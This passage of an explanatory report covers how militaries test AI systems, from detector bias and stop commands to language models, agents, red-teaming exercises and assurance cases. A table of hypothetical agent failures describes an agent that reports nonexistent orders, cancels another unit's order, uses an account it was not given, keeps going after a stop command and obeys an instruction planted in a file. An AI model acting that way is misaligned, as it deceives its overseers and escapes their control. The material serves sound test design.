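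The US requirement to evaluate interpretability is firmer than NATO's promise that AI will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", but neither sets a scale or a pass mark. The US Department of Defense suggests in its guidebook on developmental testing that explanation software can help testers and users understand what influences a model's output. No ministry appears to have published an experiment testing whether explanations improve soldiers' decisions when they use a system in service.

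### Bias against people

"Bias" can mean that a system makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others, or that it performs worse on some targets or in some regions. The basic measure is the same for both:

$$\text{Gap} = \left|\frac{\text{errors}_A}{n_A} - \frac{\text{errors}_B}{n_B}\right|$$

Suppose an army uses software to select soldiers for a leadership course, and it wrongly rejects 40 of 400 qualified men and 10 of 50 qualified women. The error rate is 10 percent for men and 20 percent for women, a gap of 10 percentage points that does not show in the overall error rate of 11 percent.

 

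The smallest group usually limits what a fairness test can prove. With only 50 women in this test, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide. The women's true error rate could be anywhere from about 1.5 points lower than the men's to about 21.5 points higher, so the army can't yet rule out chance as the cause of the gap.

The team must also decide which errors to compare. Suppose software screens two units of 1,000 people for security risks. It flags 90 percent of real risks and 5 percent of innocent people in both, which sounds fair. But if unit A has 100 real risks and unit B has 20, the results differ:

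| | Real risks flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Unit B | 18 | 49 | 27% |

A flagged member of unit B is much more likely to be innocent. Equalizing the last column would generally make the other error rates unequal, so a requirement that software be "fair" means little until someone chooses which measure of fairness to use. The Department of Defense defines equitable AI as "fair" and operating "in an unbiased manner". Neither that definition nor the British rules specify a measure.

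The US Department of Defense warns that bias is particularly hard to detect when it affects groups that the data do not identify. If personnel files omit ethnicity, for example, nobody can directly compare a system's results across ethnic groups.

### Bias between targets and regions

A detector that finds 94 percent of trucks but only half of tanks endangers the soldiers who rely on it. Testers can treat this gap as a reliability problem, although it is not unfair to anyone in the usual sense.

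A detector can mistake civilian vehicles for military ones more often in some regions than in others. Suppose most of the training photographs come from the north of a country. The detector mistakes 20 of 1,000 northern tractors for armored vehicles, but 80 of 1,000 southern ones, because southern farmers use an older, boxier model. The error rates of 2% and 8% differ by 6 percentage points, and a southern farmer is four times as likely as a northern one to be shown as an enemy on a soldier's screen. If the regions differ in ethnicity or religion, the risk falls unequally on those groups, even though the network has never processed a face.

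NATO promises to minimize bias against "individual traits, such as gender, ethnicity or personal attributes". A tester who read this literally might examine personnel software thoroughly but not check whether the training images for a vehicle-recognition system include enough tractors.

An army may also introduce bias on purpose. If it fears an ambush in the south, it could lower the detector's confidence threshold there and accept more false reports about southern farmers. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to consider the harm from intentional bias too, and mitigate it as appropriate.

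None of the four frameworks appears to have led to published error gaps for a military system. The "model objectivity" benchmarks that the Pentagon ordered in January 2026 concern ideological tuning, so they would not provide those figures.

### What fairness and privacy could mean in India

India's ETAI framework has separate principles for fairness and privacy, but public descriptions of it include no tests for either. The two words would have to cover very different things in a weapon sensor and a personnel system:

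| | Weapon sensor | Personnel system |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Whether civilians in some places face more false reports | Whether qualified people in some groups face more rejections |
| Privacy | Who can see stored video of homes, faces and number plates, and for how long | Who can see health, pay and disciplinary records, and whether the model reveals them |

Testers can check part of the privacy column by attacking the model. In a membership test, an attacker tries to work out whether a person's record was in the training data. Suppose the attacker answers "yes" for 70 of 100 people whose records were used and for 40 of 100 whose records were not. The difference of 30 points measures the leak. If the model leaked nothing, the difference would be near zero. American live fire tests must include attempts to extract information from AI, which could serve a similar purpose.

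Fairness and privacy can also conflict. An evaluator needs to know people's ethnicity to measure the gap in error rates between ethnic groups, but a privacy rule may discourage the army from collecting that information. A separate test team could hold the sensitive data and give the developer only the error rates. Whether ETAI provides for this is not public.

### Whether the stop command works

The American principle "governable" and NATO's "governability" both require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. The UK policy is based on "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. All three require a working stop command and a person who uses it in time.

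Suppose the army connects the detector to a munition, and the munition turns toward a bus. The operator can prevent the attack only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{link}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{available}}$$

Engineering determines the last two terms on the left. If the radio takes one second to carry the command and the munition takes two seconds to turn away, the operator of a munition 20 seconds from impact has 17 seconds to notice and decide.

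Engineers can test the abort command repeatedly, including with a jammed radio or frozen software. Even after fifty successes in a row, the failure rate could still be nearly 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Engineers also need to check where the munition goes after it turns away, to confirm that the attack stops safely.

The human terms need a separate trial. Suppose 40 operators each supervise an attack in a simulator without knowing that an error is coming. Twenty-eight press the button within 17 seconds, seven press it too late and five never press it. The button worked every time it was pressed, but human control succeeded in only 70 percent of the attacks.

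The design could reduce the harm by requiring an operator to approve each attack, instead of attacking unless the operator vetoes it. If the operator is too slow, the system then loses a target instead of possibly killing a busload of people. Requiring approval is safer only if operators really examine each attack before they approve it.

The US Department of Defense advises testers to assess how a system can be deactivated and how well people and AI perform together. Where a person takes over from an unreliable model, testers should check for problems with attention, fatigue and response time. For autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 also calls for a demonstration before fielding that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. No ministry appears to have published how long a particular system takes to stop or how often people intervene successfully.

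### An experiment with West Point cadets

People who supervise AI can accept its wrong answers too readily, which researchers call automation bias, or reject its right ones, which they call algorithm aversion. Calibrated trust means avoiding both. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

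In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Everyone in the public group had attended university and was 25 or younger.

Participants decided whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. They completed five practice rounds, then ten scored rounds with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After giving an answer, they received advice in most rounds from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

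| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds counted as automation bias | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds counted as algorithm aversion | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain this, but the experiment cannot prove it. The public's practice score was about what guessing would produce, and the two surveys were three years apart, during which AI changed rapidly.

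The aversion figures need more caution. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, although the paper describes keeping only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant. If it does include them, a cadet who was right, received correct advice and changed nothing would count as averse to algorithms.

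Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds against 4.6 percent). The public hardly reacted to the description. Trusting a tested system more is reasonable, but in this experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Soldiers may therefore rely more on an AI system because their ministry calls it tested, so it matters that the description is true.

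### Why realistic errors are hard to test

Wrong advice was common in the West Point experiment, but a good military system may rarely err. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more accurate detector could therefore make soldiers worse at catching its remaining mistakes.

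Testing this under realistic conditions takes a long time. If a later version of the detector is wrong once in 200 boxes, testers need about 8,000 boxes to see 40 errors. At 24 boxes an hour, as in the earlier example, that takes more than 330 hours. Planting extra errors saves time but may put the soldiers on guard.

The choice of participants matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed nine experiments that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found weaker evidence of the bias or none. This is a good reason to test soldiers on military tasks and not to assume that every alarming result from an online experiment applies to them.

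In 2023 the Pentagon set up a center for measuring calibrated trust. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, describes research for the center with more than 80 soldiers. The researchers collected measurements in tabletop exercises, simulations and mock battles, and developed a survey about trust in AI weapons. They also used a live exercise to build a virtual experiment with the same terrain, controllers and systems. The paper's abstract gives no results.

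A survey alone cannot show whether a soldier's trust is calibrated, because the soldier may report high trust whether or not the system deserves it. Testers need to compare the soldier's reliance on the system with its errors, as in the table of accepted and rejected boxes.

*What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a British training card, summarizes an argument by the scholars Heather Roff and David Danks that predictability alone is not enough to justify trust in adaptive weapons. They want operators to understand a system's underlying dispositions as well. A tester could examine this by asking operators to predict how the system will behave in situations they have not seen before.

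### Rules for testing people and machines together

CDAO's framework for human-systems testing covers users' trust, their mental workload and the AI's transparency. The US Department of Defense wants this testing to start early, because a program may need to redesign a system that people cannot use properly, even if its model performs well. A program can often assess a plan for dividing work between people and AI before choosing a model.

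The British rules are more detailed about design. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to:

- identify the users and their needs, and write human factors requirements with acceptance criteria;
- involve users in developing and testing the system, including after software updates and retraining;
- analyze which tasks belong to people and which to the AI, in every mode of operation, so that people remain in control and accountable.

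The acceptance criteria are the most promising part. For the detector, a team could write that soldiers must reject at least 80 percent of false boxes within ten seconds during the fourth hour of a patrol. The team could then test this and find that soldiers fall short. But the ministry does not specify what the criteria should measure, so another team might require only that users find the screen "easy to read".

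The ministry also calls training critical for calibrating trust, and wants it to include unusual cases that force people to fall back on other methods. If a detector course showed only clear pictures of tanks, it would teach soldiers to expect the system to always be right.

The supporting standards do not yet fully cover AI. The older British human factors rules that teams must apply do not specifically address it. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) reports that existing pilot rating scales assess pilot and aircraft together, but that nobody has developed one specifically for testing aircraft with AI. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES)'s *Proposed Standard* is meant to guide tests of human-AI systems, but its working group has been focused on an initial outline. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) argues that testing has concentrated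 on the machine and neglected how it fits with its operators.

### Why accountability and lawfulness have no score

The US Department of Defense states that accountability for using AI is not a testing function, although test results can help leaders make informed choices. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a statement of who is accountable in each agreed context of use. It adds that responsibility does not rest solely with the operator, and that the people who chose the training data or approved the system may also have to answer for a mistake.

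Lawfulness also depends on judgment. The UK ministry requires teams to seek legal advice at the start of a project and at relevant stages afterwards. A lawyer cannot judge lawfulness from an error rate alone, because the same rate of false alarms might be acceptable over an empty desert but unlawful to rely on over a crowded town. The commander's purpose, the expected harm to civilians and the available alternatives also matter.

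It is therefore acceptable that nobody scores a system's lawfulness as a percentage, as long as the legal review rests on good measurements. A lawyer who reads that an operator can stop the munition should also learn that operators did so in only 70 percent of trials. Otherwise the review may approve a form of control that is less reliable in practice than the manual suggests.

Testers can also measure some of what accountability requires. They could choose 20 of the detector's reports from the previous month and ask the unit to identify, for each one, the software version, the soldier who accepted the box and the officer who approved that use. If the unit can do this for only 12, nobody can properly investigate the other eight. Even with complete records, a person would still have to decide who was at fault, and a named officer with no power to withdraw the detector would not be accountable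 in practice.

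## Testing language models and agents

The vehicle detector does one job, and testers can score its answers. Armed forces now also use large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can respond to almost any written request. The Pentagon's Manual 5000.101 does not yet cover these models, so much of the testing has come from pilots, contests and contracts.

Suppose the army gives the platoon's headquarters an assistant built on a language model. It summarizes patrol reports and answers questions about regulations. Like the detector, the assistant and its numbers are invented.

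### Why older test methods fit poorly

Testers could describe the detector's domain with a short list of factors such as weather and terrain. The assistant's input is whatever a soldier types. Testers can list topics, languages and document lengths, but not every wording of a question, and a model may answer one wording correctly and another wrongly.

The army can restore a boundary by approving the assistant only for certain tasks, but only if users respect the limits. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*, a law firm's analysis, includes a fictional case in which a ministry buys a tool to help analysts sort sensor data. Users gradually bring it closer to live missions, until its output contributes to a decision about a drone's task. Any tests of the tool as an analyst's aid would provide little evidence about that use.

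Free text is also harder to score than boxes. Suppose experts decide that a set of patrol reports contains 20 facts the commander needs. The assistant's summary includes 17 of them and adds two statements that are not in the reports. Its recall is 17/20, or 85 percent, and its precision is 17/19, or 89 percent. Both figures depend on the experts' list, and omitting a minefield lowers recall as much as omitting a fuel receipt unless someone assigns weights to the facts.

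Most language models also choose their words partly at random, so one good answer is weak evidence that the assistant will answer the same question correctly each time. If it answers a question correctly nine times in ten, it will get it right five times in a row only 59 percent of the time.

Suppose the supplier then releases a new version, which answers 460 of 500 test questions correctly, compared with 450 for the old one. The new version corrects 35 of the old one's mistakes but fails 25 questions that the old one got right. If both versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference of at least 10 questions about a quarter of the time. The army should look closely at the 25 new failures, especially if they all concern the same regulation.

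### Question sets and who marks the answers

The most direct test is a set of questions taken from the work the model will do. In February 2024, Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, announced that it would build such tests for the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO. One proposed task was organizing the findings of after-action reports, which units write after an exercise or battle. Scale planned to combine measured scores with user feedback and to identify models ready to support military applications.

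There appears to be no public account of which tests Scale delivered or which models passed. Scale also had a commercial interest in the field, since its announcement named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among its customers. That is a good reason for a ministry to keep some test questions of its own, though it doesn't show that Scale's tests were biased. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon lead its own tests instead of relying on vendors or ad hoc evaluations, and keep testing models after it buys them.

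Keeping test material secret matters more for questions put to a language model than it did for photographs of trucks. Developers train language models on much of the public internet, so a published question may end up in the training data along with its answer. A high score would then reflect the model's memory of the answers.

Somebody also has to mark the answers. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark but unlike most staff work. Experts can judge a summary properly, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. Testers can instead use a second language model as the marker, provided they check it against experts first. Suppose both mark the same 200 answers:

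| | Experts accept | Experts reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Model accepts** | 145 | 20 |
| **Model rejects** | 5 | 30 |

The model agrees with the experts on 88 percent of the answers, which sounds respectable. But it accepts 20 of the 50 bad ones, and it would report a pass rate of 83 percent where the experts found 75 percent. Testers can correct for this:

$$\text{true pass rate} = \frac{a - f}{h - f}$$

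Here *a* is the share of answers that the model accepts, *h* is the share of good answers it accepts (97 percent), and *f* is the share of bad answers it accepts (40 percent). If the model accepts 88 percent of a later batch, the corrected pass rate is about 85 percent. The correction assumes that the model makes the same kinds of mistake on the new batch. If a new version of the assistant writes more persuasively, the model might accept more of its bad answers, so experts need to check a fresh sample each time.

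### Red teaming by clinicians and the public

Question sets cover only failures that someone anticipated. Red teaming, a deliberate search for failures, can find others. CDAO has tried it with large groups of outsiders and staff.

The office opened its first "bias bounty" to the public in 2024. It ran from January 29 to February 27 and focused on open-source chatbots, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). HSToday reported that participants needed no coding experience and could earn money for what they found. The department said only that it "may" use the results in research and policy. The numbers of participants and findings do not appear to be public.

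More is known about a later exercise on military medicine, which CDAO ran with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tested three popular language models on summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. They used fictional patients, and the organizers hid the models' names to prevent bias, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025). The participants made more than 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases, some related to demographics.

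This is a much better test than asking engineers to imagine what a doctor might type. But the number of findings is hard to interpret because CDAO did not publish how many conversations the participants had. Eight hundred findings would be alarming in 4,000 conversations but might not be in 400,000. Even dividing by that total would not give an ordinary failure rate, because the participants were looking for problems. The count also covers "potential" problems, some of which may have been duplicates or harmless.

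Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025) reported that CDAO planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors and tools. CDAO also told DefenseScoop that it was writing a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises. The three models must be well out of date by now, but testers can put a question that exposed a dangerous summary to every new model, so the datasets may be the most lasting result. Testers would need to reword some of the questions each time, in case a supplier had fixed only the model's responses to the original wording.

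### What CDAO's early work led to

These exercises took place alongside Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up in August 2023 to study generative AI. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) lists four technical problems that restricted where the department could use the technology: invented answers, poor explainability, security weaknesses and "limited test and evaluation techniques." The task force recommended placing test teams inside pilot projects and asked CDAO to work with the operational test office, DOT&E, on adopting new test techniques. The summary came out ten months after the Scale announcement, so the work announced then had evidently not closed the gap in testing.

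In December 2024 CDAO closed the task force and created a cell to field AI tools faster. It also published a generative AI version of the Responsible AI Toolkit. According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the toolkit gives project leaders assessments and tools for applying the department's earlier guidance on generative AI. As with the original toolkit, a completed assessment without test results is only documentary evidence.

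The program is difficult to follow further. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* reproduces the announcement of the medical exercise, which called continued testing of this kind "critical" to the new cell. On a later version of CDAO's website, the page for the work, *AI Assurance*, contained only the words "Coming Soon". Testing may well have continued inside the department, where much of it would be classified.

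### Agents that take actions

An agent is a language model connected to software tools, so that it can carry out a task in several steps. One of the Pentagon's priority projects, Agent Network, is meant to develop agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", in the words of the January 2026 strategy. (A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.)

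Suppose the army lets its assistant order spare parts. To replace a drone's rotors, it has to look up the part, check the stock, fill in an order and send it to the right depot. Small error rates add up over such a sequence. If each of *k* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the task, then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^k$$

An agent that succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time completes 82 percent of its 20-step tasks. At 95 percent a step, it completes only 36 percent. Real agents can do better by noticing and correcting mistakes, or worse if one mistake leads to others, so testers have to run whole tasks.

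They can do this in a sandbox, a copy of the army's systems in which an order has no real effect. Reading the agent's final message is not enough. Testers also need to examine what it did:

| What testers examine | A failure they might find |
|---|---|
| The stores system afterwards | The agent reports an order that does not exist |
| The steps along the way | It gets the rotors by canceling another unit's order |
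| Its permissions | It uses an account that the task did not require |
| Its response to a stop command | It continues after a supervisor cancels the task |
| Its response to misleading documents | It follows an instruction that an outsider placed in a file |

An agent could deliver the rotors on time in every trial and still fail most of these checks. Reporting only its success rate would hide those failures, just as average recall hid the missed tanks.

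A sandbox may lack the slow networks, wrong stock records and impatient officers of a real depot. If the agent does well in the sandbox, the army could let it prepare real orders, require a clerk to approve each one, and count how many the clerk corrects.

### The UK's AI Model Arena

Britain has built a shared system for comparing suppliers' models. The Defence AI Centre, the part of the UK Ministry of Defence that promotes the use of AI, developed the AI Model Arena with the company Advai and a government investment fund. It went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells. The ministry's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes a system that can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security.

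*The AI Model Arena* (Fawcett, 2025) describes how Advai designs tests for a use the customer chooses, such as object detection or information retrieval. Suppliers submit trained models through a common interface, every model undergoes the same tests, and the results appear on a leaderboard. Advai measures whether a model behaves consistently in expected conditions (reliability), at the edges of those conditions (robustness), and under attack (security).

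Identical tests are a clear improvement on comparing sales demonstrations. Consistency alone isn't enough, because an assistant can give the same wrong answer every time, but the ministry's separate category for performance should catch that. Fawcett also gives the company's own estimate that the Arena can evaluate up to 20 times more models than a traditional pilot, in half the time and for less money.

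In September 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence opened *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, a competition to provide vision software for a swarm of drones. The software is for object detection rather than information retrieval, which would probably involve language models. In the first stage, from September 16 to October 11, the ministry planned to test models on a dataset that it would explain to suppliers at a briefing. Suppliers who reached the second stage would work with military users and "increasingly representative data" until October 30. A third stage is due in early 2027. Testing the leaders again on different data is sensible because the best score in a large field is usually partly due to luck.

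The ministry uses Arena results to decide which products deserve further attention, "ahead of the more comprehensive testing associated with pre-deployment stages", so a good result does not amount to approval. The evaluations are based partly on the directive JSP 936. A team could presumably reuse the results as evidence, but would still have to show that the complete system works in its intended setting. The ministry also expects the Arena to eventually give the same insight as more intensive reviews in much less time. Buyers may be tempted to skip those reviews, particularly as the ministry has sent AI purchases through a three-month fast-track process since April 2026, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*.

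The ministry has run language model trials outside the Arena. A £200,000 contract listed in Stotles' *DAIC LLM Next Phase* paid for experiments with software that finds relevant passages in the ministry's policies and regulations and uses a model to write an answer from them. Testers can check these systems fairly well because each answer should match a known passage.

Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported in November that the UK Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. That may be reasonable for a short memo by someone who knows the subject. But if nobody records where staff used AI, the ministry cannot determine how often AI errors reach finished documents.

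NATO's certification standard and the test criteria of India's ETAI framework are not public, so it is unclear whether either covers language models. NATO's and ETAI's principles are general enough to apply to a chatbot, but a tester would still need questions, a marking scheme and a pass mark.

### What the 30-day rule requires

Testers of language models are short of time mainly because new versions come out so often. In the Department of War's strategy of January 9, 2026, under the heading "AI Model Parity", Secretary Pete Hegseth directed CDAO to arrange with vendors for the department to be able to deploy each new model within 30 days of its public release. He made this a primary criterion for buying models.

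Read strictly, Hegseth's order requires CDAO to make such quick deployment possible. It doesn't require every unit to adopt every model within a month, so a commander could presumably keep an older version that works. But the strategy applies "across all echelons" and doesn't distinguish between a model that drafts emails and one that helps choose targets. The rule itself mentions no test that a model must pass during the 30 days.

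### Which tests fit into 30 days

A good deal of testing fits if the army prepares before the new model comes out. These are rough estimates for the invented assistant:

| Test | Time needed | Fits? |
|---|---|---|
| Run 3,000 existing questions, with a model as marker | 1 day | Yes |
| Two experts each mark 500 answers, at 6 minutes an answer | 100 hours of work | Yes |
| Red teaming by a permanent team | 1 to 2 weeks | Yes |
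| Agent tasks in an existing sandbox | 1 to 2 weeks | Probably |
| Write and check questions for a new task | Several weeks | Only just |
| Field trial with a platoon | Months, including planning | No |
| Watch how users' habits change | Months | No |

Language models are faster to test than drones. A computer could put the questions for 2,995 clean trials to a model in a day, while the drone would need more than two years of flights. Marking the answers would take longer, about 150 hours of experts' time at three minutes each.

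Most of the tests that don't fit into a month involve people. A month is too short to learn whether soldiers gradually stop checking the summaries or begin to use the assistant for work that nobody approved. The army can partly rely on earlier field trials, but only if the new version replaces an older one in the same job.

Security authorization often delays software longer than testing does. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, US naval officer Courtney (2026) finds that all three services he studied routinely take three to six months or longer to grant an authorization to operate, the security permission to run software on a military network. In the Army, permission for an office network does not extend to devices in the field. Even if the department dropped every performance test, it could still miss the 30-day target.

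Courtney also finds that the services have no joint standard for how much evidence is enough. Each chooses its own sample sizes and statistical methods, and none has to accept another's results. If the Navy has already tested the assistant on 3,000 questions, the Army might save weeks by accepting those results and adding a few hundred questions of its own. Such sharing would speed up adoption without lowering the standard of evidence. Courtney proposes a certification pathway with tiers of assurance, among other changes.

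The testing workload is growing too. The Pentagon allowed leading models from only one company on its most highly classified networks until May 1, 2026, when it raised the number to eight companies, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. If each company released four models a year, a new one would arrive about every 11 days, and testers with 30 days for each would usually be working on two or three at once.

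### What NSPM-11 adds

President Donald Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI, NSPM-11, on June 5, 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The full text, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), supports that reading but contains more about testing than the January strategy does.

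"Assurance" is one of the memorandum's four pillars, beside adoption, adaptation and accountability. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and they must test it rigorously. The president defined each term:

- **Reliability:** performing as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- **Robustness:** maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions.
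- **Steerability:** the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives.
- **Controllability:** the ability to monitor a system and correct it when needed.

A language model cannot literally perform "without failure", so testers will have to decide which wrong answers count as failures. The definition of robustness, like the British one, covers more than the intended conditions, but it requires continued performance, whereas the British one requires an appropriate response. An assistant that declined to answer a question outside its approved tasks might meet only the British definition.

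The president gave two orders that could affect testing directly. The director of national intelligence and the secretary of war, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, had 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit standard test methods for national security AI. White House officials review the methods before publication, and the government will publish them only "where appropriate", so outsiders may see only part of them. The president also gave the secretary of war 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, and ordered annual reviews after that.

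Another provision requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule is mainly about keeping control of the technology in wartime, but it should also stop a supplier from quietly replacing a model the army has tested with one it has not tested.

The 30-day deadline for deploying models comes from the January strategy, although Kane and Chaudhry attribute it to NSPM-11. In NSPM-11, the president told agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and to revise their procurement processes within 120 days. Kane and Chaudhry also criticize the memorandum for not identifying an office responsible for assurance or directing funds to it. This is largely fair. The president named the officials who must write the test methods but nobody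 to run assurance as a whole, and the plans for a new AI test range depend on Congress providing money.

### Language models in the 2026 Iran campaign

The most consequential known use came before NSPM-11. During Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran, Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System platform. According to Kane and Chaudhry, this helped the command generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They put the total at 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day.

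Kane and Chaudhry do not describe any tests of Claude in this role before it was used. The military or the companies may have tested it thoroughly and kept the results secret. Any such tests would not have had to follow the detailed rules in Manual 5000.101 on withheld data and human-machine teams, though the department's general rules on operational testing presumably applied to Maven.

The speed alone does not show that people failed to check the targets. At ten minutes each, 1,000 targets take 167 hours to review, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. The important figures are the share of proposed targets that were wrong and the share of those errors that analysts caught. If 2 percent were wrong and analysts caught 70 percent of those, six bad targets would get through in a day. A test could measure both rates by having analysts review realistic cases, with known errors mixed in, at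 the pace of a real campaign.

A test would have to cover Maven as a whole. A language model can summarize an intelligence report accurately and still recommend a bad target because the report is ten years old. Testing Claude alone would miss that error, just as testing the detector alone would miss a broken radio.

### The case for speed and the critics' case

Hegseth justifies the 30-day rule by saying that new models are "smarter and more robust every day" and that the department cannot work with versions that are months or years old. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that the department had "historically not deployed AI to its full potential", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth also wants to give AI to operators, collect their feedback within days and learn from it.

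Delaying an update does have drawbacks. Suppose soldiers ask the assistant 10,000 questions a day, and a new version would cut wrong answers from 4 percent to 2 percent. Waiting six months instead of one would cause about 30,000 extra wrong answers, and an enemy with the better model would gain an advantage in the meantime. But this estimate holds only if the new version is better at the army's own questions. The army needs to test for that, because a model can improve at mathematics and programming while getting worse at summarizing patrol reports.

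Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago, but they object that the Pentagon has not built up its ability to evaluate what it adopts. They argue that "test now, deploy forever", which suited systems with one fixed task, is obsolete for models that do many tasks and keep changing. To show that reliability is uneven, they cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those models are now old, and the rates are a poor guide to how a current model with access to the right documents would perform. The wide range still supports testing each model on each task.

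They also warn that rushed testing can slow real adoption, because operators may learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has mapped how it fails. They say the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has not commented on the projects' status.

The privacy group EPIC raises a different concern in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing the administration of supporting constitutional rights and privacy only in words. A better question set would not answer that objection, because a model can be highly accurate at illegal surveillance.

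The two sides are easier to reconcile if the time for testing depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Thirty days is probably enough for an assistant that finds regulations, and a soldier who gets a strange answer can look up the original. A model that proposes targets needs a proper trial with the people who have to catch its errors, and a month is too short for that. A House subcommittee's draft from May 2026 comes close to this distinction. One section of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have CDAO create a rapid deployment framework for models on the department's general AI platforms. Another would require rules on testing, human involvement and "rapid revalidation" for AI that materially influences decisions about the use of force.

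## Approval, waivers, monitoring and audits

Even after a detector tests well, somebody has to decide whether all the evidence together justifies putting it into service. Somebody also has to keep checking it afterwards, because the model, the enemy and the season all change.

### Building an assurance case

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written by a group led by CDAO staff, proposes a process built on assurance cases. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. In this process, every case starts from the same main claim, which is roughly that the system will do what its owners intend, within its stated scope and for as long as they use it, without posing unacceptable risks.

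The team then breaks this claim into smaller ones that it can support with evidence. For the invented vehicle detector, part of the case might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It finds at least 90 percent of vehicles in view | It found 270 of 300 in a trial | The true rate could be as low as 86 percent |
| Soldiers notice its boxes | A platoon noticed 60 of 72 correct boxes | The platoon overlooked one in six |
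| It warns the soldier about snow | It gave correct warnings on nine of ten snowy flights | Ten flights are very few |
| Decoys rarely fool it | It resisted attacks on digital pictures | Nobody has put a decoy in a field |
| Somebody will notice if it gets worse | The team has written a monitoring plan | Nobody has tried the plan |

The argument explains why these smaller claims add up to the main one. It can fail even if all the evidence is sound. If the trial took place in July, for example, the team has to explain why the result should hold in January. A reviewer who reads only the evidence column could easily overlook a missing explanation.

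Small doubts also add up. Suppose the main claim depends on all five smaller claims, and a reviewer gives each of them a 95 percent chance of being true. If the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all five are true is

$$0.95^5 \approx 77\%$$

If the doubts are related, the figure could be anywhere from 75 to 95 percent. So even when each of the five claims looks safe, the main claim can have nearly a one in four chance of being false.

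Kapusta and colleagues want a single case for each system because separate offices can approve their own parts and miss a danger that involves more than one part. In their example, security testers look for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Neither group asks whether a misleading pattern in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously. The offices also use different words for risk, and developers waste time repeating tests to satisfy each office.

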